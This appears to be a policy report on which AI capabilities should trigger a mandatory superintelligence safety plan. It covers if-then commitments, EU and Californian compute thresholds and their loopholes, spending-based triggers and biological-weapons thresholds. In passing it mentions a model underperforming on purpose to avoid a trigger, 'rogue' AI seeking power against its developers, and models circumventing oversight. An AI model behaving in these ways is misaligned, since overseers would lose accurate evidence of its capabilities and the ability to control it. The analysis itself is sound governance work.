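# Which AI capabilities should trigger a mandatory superintelligence safety plan?

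## What a trigger is for and how to judge one

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but some people who build AI expect to come close soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of the present trend would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

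Definitions of superintelligence vary, which affects when a legal duty would begin. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Congress has not passed, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower bar than far exceeding them, so a duty that began at superintelligence would begin at quite different times depending on which of the two the definition required.

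Some people want to require developers to give the public a plan well before that point. A superintelligence safety plan is a developer's written account of how it would keep its systems safe up to and including superintelligence. It covers the steps the developer would take, the evidence each step needs, and the conditions under which the developer would stop. The duty to write one would start at a trigger, which is a condition stated in advance that makes an action mandatory once a system meets it.

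A plan concerns models that nobody has trained yet, which distinguishes it from the safety work that developers already do. Safeguards apply to an existing model, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents or strong security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run). Test reports record what a model could do when someone tested it. A developer could do both well and still have no idea how its staff would check the work of a system whose reasoning they can no longer follow.

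### If-then commitments

Much of the reasoning for tying duties to capabilities comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, he explained what he called if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until risk mitigations Y are in place.

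His worked example is a model that acts as an expert adviser on weapons. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them would want to. A model that could give expert advice by chat would make that knowledge available to anyone with access to the model.

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the duty a tripwire. In this case, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly defines the novice as someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance as one above 10 percent.

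Someone then has to find out whether a given model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make the weapon in a laboratory with the model's help, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can run parts of it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties or, far more cheaply, ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duty starts when a model appears close to the tripwire in tests, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

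The required response is to restrict release to settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and to store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal is political, because someone who thinks the capability is a year away and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same commitment. The sceptic expects to do little beyond the testing. The commitment also helps a developer plan. If it expects to reach the capability in two years, it knows what it must have ready by then and can hire accordingly. Anthropic reported that its commitments had this effect on its security and safety teams.

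Not every capability deserves this treatment. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out criteria for a good tripwire:

- It connects to a plausible account of how harm would come about.
- The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.
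- The mitigations are hard. If a developer could fix the problem quickly and cheaply, it could do so as soon as the risk looked remotely plausible, and nobody would need a commitment.
- The description is concrete enough to guide a "limit eval", his term for the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

He offered six candidates: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion, and one for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The last is the closest thing in his work to a trigger for a superintelligence plan. He reasoned that a model able to stand in for top researchers might amount to hundreds of thousands of extra staff, and that the resulting acceleration could bring on many dangers too fast for anyone to respond to them one at a time. He therefore wanted preparation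 in advance, even for risks that seem speculative. This would include security that could keep the weights from well-resourced spy agencies, a framework for regulatory oversight and international coordination, and a plan for avoiding and detecting "rogue" AI, meaning models that seek power against their developers' intentions. Ideally, the plan for rogue AI would have wide backing from the researchers who specialise in that problem. These measures are a reasonable first draft of a superintelligence plan.

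A duty to plan for superintelligence differs from the weapons adviser example, where the capability in the "if" is itself the danger and the "then" contains it. The danger here comes from a later system, and the trigger is only a sign that such a system is coming. A test could therefore measure the current model perfectly and still trigger the duty too late to be useful.

Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in the scheme. He wrote that no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary commitments are unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

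### Why binding rules did not come first

An alternative is to require a plan from every large developer now, without waiting for a trigger. The main argument against this is that rules written before anyone understands a risk tend to be bad.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Legislation written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says this happened repeatedly with Anthropic's voluntary framework. With a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's framework. So Anthropic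 first backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had reached a similar position from a different starting point. He feared that waiting for mature science could take decades, so he wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and revise them often, much as they release software. He suggested that legislators require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, but let them decide the details.

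By June 2026 Amodei thought the time for transparency alone had passed. Evidence from the preceding months had changed his mind, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says proved the cyber risks of frontier AI to be real. He now wants rules modelled on aviation, under which outside experts would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added speed limits to these proposals to prevent full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement.

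Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind, so he has a stake in his account of why they should have waited. The remark about the 95 percent is still persuasive, partly because it criticizes Anthropic's own framework. It is a strong argument against a statute that lists what a superintelligence plan must contain, but a weaker one against requiring a plan at all, since the developer would write the contents and could revise them. Waiting for evidence is also risky. In Amodei's own story, the model that convinced him existed before the binding rules did. That order of events may be tolerable for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can patch, but it would be a poor way to learn about superintelligence.

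### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States appears to require a plan for superintelligence itself. The closest is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law, according to the legislative digest at CalMatters, a large developer must write, implement and publish a framework for its most advanced models, and must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer could include a superintelligence plan in that framework, but nothing in the digest requires one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to respond to. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*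 (2026), New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress had passed no general AI law by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 does give officials one planning duty. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* says that a committee under the Secretary of Defense must develop policies for adopting AI, analyse its risks and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Lawfare adds that the committee's work includes planning for far more advanced systems than today's. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would reportedly make developers publish safety plans, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

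A duty to plan for superintelligence would therefore be new in American law, and lawmakers would have to choose a trigger for it. Existing thresholds, including the amounts of training compute that California and the European Union use to identify the largest models, trigger other duties.

### Three tests of a trigger

**Measurability** is how reliably two competent parties would agree on whether a system has met the trigger. Early company frameworks did poorly on this. Karnofsky, for example, criticized OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for leaving too much room for interpretation. His limit evals are a remedy. One such test is whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. This is expensive to check, but people can observe whether it happens.

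**Warning time** is the time between the detection of a trigger and the arrival of the danger it is meant to precede. It must be at least as long as lead time, which is the time a developer needs to write a plan, have someone check it, and put it into effect.

Suppose the danger arrives 12 months after a model first meets the trigger, and testers need 3 months to establish that the model has met it. The warning time is then 12 − 3 = 9 months, so a plan that takes 10 months would finish a month late.

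Any of several changes would make up the missing month. Legislators could choose a trigger that models meet a month earlier, testers could finish in two months, or developers could do a month of the planning in advance. The law could also order a developer to halt until its plan is ready, as an if-then commitment would. A halt gains that month only if the danger would have come from that developer and not from a rival.

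The 12-month gap is the least certain figure in the calculation, because nobody knows its true length and AI itself may change it. If AI systems take over enough of the research to double the pace of progress, the gap shrinks to 6 months. Detection still takes 3 months, so a plan that takes 10 months arrives 7 months late. A trigger that easily meets the condition at today's pace can fail badly under the faster progress that makes a superintelligence plan urgent, so the condition should hold for the shortest plausible gap, not just the average one.

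The last test is **resistance to gaming**. Gaming means preventing or delaying a trigger from firing without reducing the danger. A developer can do this by testing half-heartedly, because a model that seems to lack a capability may show it after better prompting, further training or access to more tools. A model can do it by underperforming on purpose. A developer that actually removes dangerous knowledge from its model isn't gaming the trigger, even if the trigger doesn't fire as a result, because the removal also reduces the danger.

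The tests can conflict. A trigger that two parties can easily agree on is often a crude proxy for the danger, and crude proxies are easier to evade.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways. It can fire when the danger is not coming (a false alarm), or it can fire too late to help, or not at all, when the danger is coming (a missed alarm).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 models take a test scored out of 100, and that 4 of them are forerunners of something dangerous. With the threshold at 80, the trigger fires for 3 models. It catches 2 forerunners, misses the other 2, and raises 1 false alarm. With the threshold at 60, it fires for 10 models, catching all 4 forerunners but raising 6 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a test that better separates forerunners from harmless models.

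With his buffer, Karnofsky accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. Legislators face the same tradeoff when they decide whether to act. Ziosi and colleagues call it an evidence dilemma, in which a premature response risks entrenching ineffective policies and a late one could leave society exposed to serious harm.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed alarm would do, which in turn depends on what the trigger requires. A false alarm that halts a release loses the developer revenue and keeps a useful product from the public, while one that only requires a plan takes some months of staff time and produces a document that may be useful later. A missed alarm could mean that superintelligence arrives before its developer has a plan. The threshold for requiring a plan should therefore probably be well below the threshold for a pause. It should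 not be so low that every new model meets it, because developers would then learn to file the same document each time, and critics already say that companies have passed earlier triggers without much effect.

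## Training compute as a trigger: the European and Californian lines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For years, models trained with more compute were more capable, and the improvement followed regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Compute was therefore an obvious stand-in for capability when lawmakers first wanted to single out the most advanced models. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26, ten times higher. Legislators could use either threshold to trigger a mandatory superintelligence safety plan.

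### How to count it

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, training takes about six operations per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). About two of the six go into predicting the next token, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

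A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well over the European line and a little more than a third of the Californian one. To reach 10^26, the same model would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

Outsiders often know neither number, but they can estimate training compute from the hardware. If a developer uses 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, the cluster does 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. The training run would pass the European line after about two weeks and the Californian line after about 145 days. An error in the number of chips, the length of the run or the 40 percent throws the estimate off by the same proportion, so two careful outsiders can easily disagree by a factor of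 two.

The rule of thumb covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Compute used in these later stages has to be counted separately, and they cause much of the trouble with using compute as a trigger.

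### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives that figure in its text as of 27 July 2026. The cumulative total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as for pre-training, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles).

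Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). A provider whose model crosses the compute line must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, collect information about serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

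The provider itself must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that a model will meet it. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* explains the rule by noting that developers plan training well ahead and allocate the compute before they start. A provider that has allocated compute for a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP already knows the total, so its two weeks can begin before training does.

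Exceeding the line creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

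### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 measures training compute in a similar way. AGORA's text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification after the original run. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

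Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Large frontier developers must also publish the safety framework described earlier, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with their reasons. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A federal draft has since reused these figures. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.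 The developer sends the state summaries about this internal use, normally every three months. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The requirement about internal use is the part of SB 53 closest to a superintelligence plan. A developer would probably use its most advanced systems internally before selling them, and a plan would have to explain how staff would supervise them there. But the revenue test could wrongly exempt a laboratory with billions from investors and no products from the framework requirement, because it has almost no revenue, even if it trained a model far above 10^26 FLOP.

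California and the EU also revise their thresholds differently. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature has to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These criteria resemble the previous section's tests for a good trigger, and they suggest that California's legislators knew the threshold might become outdated.

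### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator can know a model's training compute before the model exists, so a compute trigger can take effect when the developer orders the chips. Testing a capability takes weeks or months and can start only after the model is trained, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability this way already has the dangerous model.

Big training runs are also hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up requires scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could track those resources to see which companies were doing it. Scaling laws gave them a rough idea of what each run would produce.

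A compute threshold could apply to only a few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts someone else's small model can tell at once that it is far below the threshold, without paying for any testing.

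Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities look for dangers somebody has already thought of. A compute limit does not depend on identifying dangers in advance, so it also covers a model that goes wrong in a way nobody predicted. They want governments to be able to halt training above a limit, which is far more drastic than requiring a plan.

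### Both lines are behind the frontier

Developers had probably crossed both lines before legislators adopted them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is twice the line the EU adopted more than a year later. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, which is more than four times the line California wrote into law that September. Its estimate for the next version, Grok 4, is about 5 × 10^26.

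So at least one developer had passed each line before the law containing it existed. A planning duty attached to either line would apply from the first day to the developers already above it, so it would not signal that anything had changed. It would work much like the rule considered earlier that would require a plan from every large developer now.

More than three years after GPT-4 came out, nobody has built superintelligence, so a plan required at 10^25 FLOP would have been ready in time even if it had taken years to write. That is reassuring but not very informative about warning time, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found that models become particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used the same threshold, and its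 supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the next generation of models.

The number of models over the European line is also growing. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models with systemic risk to a handful of companies, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of that month. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the line in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) did list a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

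More training compute no longer reliably means a better model, so a regulator who ranks models by compute could put them in the wrong order. Epoch concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 is more capable.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the pace vary a good deal, with two common ones putting the yearly reduction at a factor of 3 and a factor of 6.

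If the compute an ability takes falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g months. That is about 25 months for g = 3 (12 ÷ 0.477) and about 15 months for g = 6 (12 ÷ 0.778). The table applies both rates to an ability that takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today.

| Time from now | FLOP needed at 3x a year | FLOP needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
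| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Within 15 to 25 months, a model trained with less compute than even the European threshold could therefore be as capable as one that only just meets California's definition today.

Whether regulators should lower or raise the line depends on its purpose. A line meant to catch a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, while one meant to catch whichever models are the most advanced at the time has to rise as training budgets grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The AI Act leans towards catching the most advanced models, but the European Commission's *Recital 111* would have the threshold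 track both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, which can require moving it in opposite directions.

A compute threshold for superintelligence plans should mostly catch the most advanced models, because a developer at the frontier would presumably reach superintelligence first. The threshold should therefore rise over time, but stay somewhat below the compute used to train those models in case a method that needs less compute overtakes them.

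An earlier draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The rule would then have adjusted automatically as training became more efficient. But someone would have had to decide from benchmark scores what such a 2024 model could do, and the rule would have lost most of its simplicity. The final version dropped this provision.

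### What a training count leaves out

Inference is the computation a model does when someone uses it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks the longer it reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

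Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for inference can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100. At that rate, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. They warn that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the EU threshold nor President Biden's 2023 federal threshold, which no longer applies, attaches any obligation to inference.

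A company with hundreds of millions of users could not afford to spend 1,000 times as much on every answer, but a developer could easily afford it for a small number of valuable problems. Its own AI research is the most obvious candidate. Leaving out inference compute is therefore a more serious gap for a superintelligence trigger than for most other uses of the threshold.

**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. If nobody counts the compute used to train the teacher, the student appears to have needed very little. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the distillation loophole and finds it in accounting rules proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume that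 reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of 10. At that factor, a student that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^26 and cross California's line.

**Reinforcement learning.** When regulators first proposed compute thresholds, pre-training took about 99 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to rise. California's SB 53 formally closes this gap by including reinforcement learning in its count, but the rule is hard to apply. A developer can keep training an existing model for months and may cross the threshold long after its originally planned run. Much of the work also consists of the model attempting tasks, which is the same computation as ordinary use, so a regulator has to decide how much of it counts as training.

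**Separate runs.** Training often crashes, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice, and whether compute spent on an experimental technique that achieved nothing should count at all. A developer can also enlarge a finished model instead of training a big one from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Or it can have dozens of small models work together, each of which may be far below the threshold, and no law adds up their training compute.

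Regulators could answer each of these questions, and Pistillo and Villalobos propose answers to several. For the Biden order, for instance, they proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. But every such rule makes the total harder to calculate, and two states could set the same legal threshold and still disagree about which models it covers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case concerns automated research. Suppose a developer uses a model above the line to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the line. The new model may be more dangerous than the first, but its own training compute is too low to activate the trigger. If AI systems were improving AI quickly, this could happen several times in a row. Training compute would then fall as the danger grew, making the trigger least reliable when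 a warning of superintelligence was most needed.

### Staying below the line on purpose

Most of these techniques are ordinary engineering. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, not to escape the law. For a regulator, though, the effect is the same as deliberate evasion, and the motive is hard to prove.

A developer that wants to stay below the line could stop pre-training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and rely on inference for further gains. Where the law leaves the question open, it could classify the generation of synthetic data as research. It could also under-report its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European and American rules, like the UK's voluntary scheme, rely on developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical check. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to keep records of large customers and verify what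 they report, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would work best for developers that rent their computers, since one that owns its data centres would be verifying its own figures.

Reporting in California may soon go further. A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would include some of the inference that a count of training compute leaves out. It would also be easy to understate, because a developer may use the same chips to help a human programmer in the morning and to run automated experiments at night.

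### A trigger on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after they wrote the paper. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count spending on compute alone.

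They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole, because one failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer constantly modifies its models, combines them with other software, and uses some of them to build or monitor others.

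Some of the risks are not properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or management might quietly abolish the committee meant to supervise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a system can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

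A trigger based on spending also has practical advantages. Legislators understand budgets better than reinforcement learning, and companies change more slowly than models. Nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a law covering only models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A spending threshold avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a developer tests its models.

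This suits a superintelligence plan better than it suits most safety duties. The plan describes what an organisation will do over several years, including with models it hasn't designed yet, so the organisation is the natural unit to regulate. The trigger would also cover laboratories with rich investors but no revenue, which SB 53 mostly exempts.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick for decades, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They expect any attempt to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

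They take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies spending well below $1 billion will have them, and a rule for the biggest spenders will miss those companies. They concede that they have no very good answer for AI behind the frontier, and argue only that the firms at the frontier would still need their own rules. That reply is reasonable for a superintelligence plan. It would fail if a small laboratory found a radically cheaper method, but the European and Californian compute lines would probably fail then too.

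A bigger weakness of the threshold as a trigger is that spending is almost no guide to how close a company is to superintelligence, so the threshold establishes who must write a plan but not when the plan will be needed. Two developers that each spend $2 billion may be years apart in what their systems can do. A developer's status also wouldn't change when its systems began to do most of its research, because it would have passed $1 billion long before.

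### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe compute as an initial filter that identifies a small group of models, whose capabilities are then assessed by other methods. Ansari regards training compute as an incomplete guide to capability but still calls it a useful and even necessary pre-screen. The European presumption already works this way, since a provider can contest it with evidence about its model.

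*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) divides researchers into those who support compute thresholds if governments design them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk, such as capability tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that advised Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

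The filter argument is stronger for a planning duty than for the duties that compute triggers today. A law that requires tests of each model above the line misses every efficient model below it. But a law that requires a plan from any developer that has ever trained a model above the line applies after a single large run, and the plan can also cover the developer's distilled models, automated research and heavy use of inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this combination of a model-based trigger and company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. A developer could then escape only by never training a large model, which would be a real disadvantage as long as large models remain the surest way to the frontier.

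Adding their spending test as an alternative would catch a developer that made that sacrifice but still spent heavily. Since false alarms do little harm here, legislators could set both thresholds low enough to include every developer with a serious chance of building superintelligence. They would still need a different kind of evidence to decide when a developer must stop drafting the plan and start carrying it out.

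## Biological-weapons thresholds: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Capability tests are the obvious source of that evidence, and developers have already acted on them for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stronger biological safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer show that their models were below the threshold, though neither claimed that its model had met it. A planning duty could also start when a developer can no longer rule out that its model has met the threshold.

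### Help for a novice and help for an expert

A biological threshold specifies who a model would help and by how much. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* (the testing report a developer publishes with a model).

Anthropic has a similar threshold called CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them.

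CB-2 concerns experts developing novel weapons. It used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under Anthropic's new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new threshold seems higher, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

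None of these definitions contains a number, so "meaningful" and "significant" leave the same room for interpretation that Karnofsky criticized in OpenAI's earlier wording.

Developers test for these abilities in several ways. They give models sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which leading models already outperform experts. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a demanding task and graders judge the results. Uplift trials, the kind of controlled comparison Karnofsky described, compare people who have the model with people who don't.

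### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger defences against misuse and theft, enough to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

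Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them anyway, because the rule covered any model the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the evidence came from uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon, red-teaming by experts, virology tasks, and tests of whether the model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. Based on this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that the model could give the level of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against.

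According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not require them, but Anthropic thought the next ones might. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a trigger known in advance helps a developer to plan.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. SecureBio, an outside group, ran biological tests and red-teaming, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but that it would treat the launch as High as a precaution. It used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August.

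The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. But in *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic who runs the website AI Safety Claims Analysis complained that OpenAI's security standard for High models is so vague that outsiders could never disprove a claim to have met it.

### The trial of 153 novices

That same summer, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to do the kind of work these thresholds describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports their trial, the largest public one of its type. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included the Claude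 Opus 4 series from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August.

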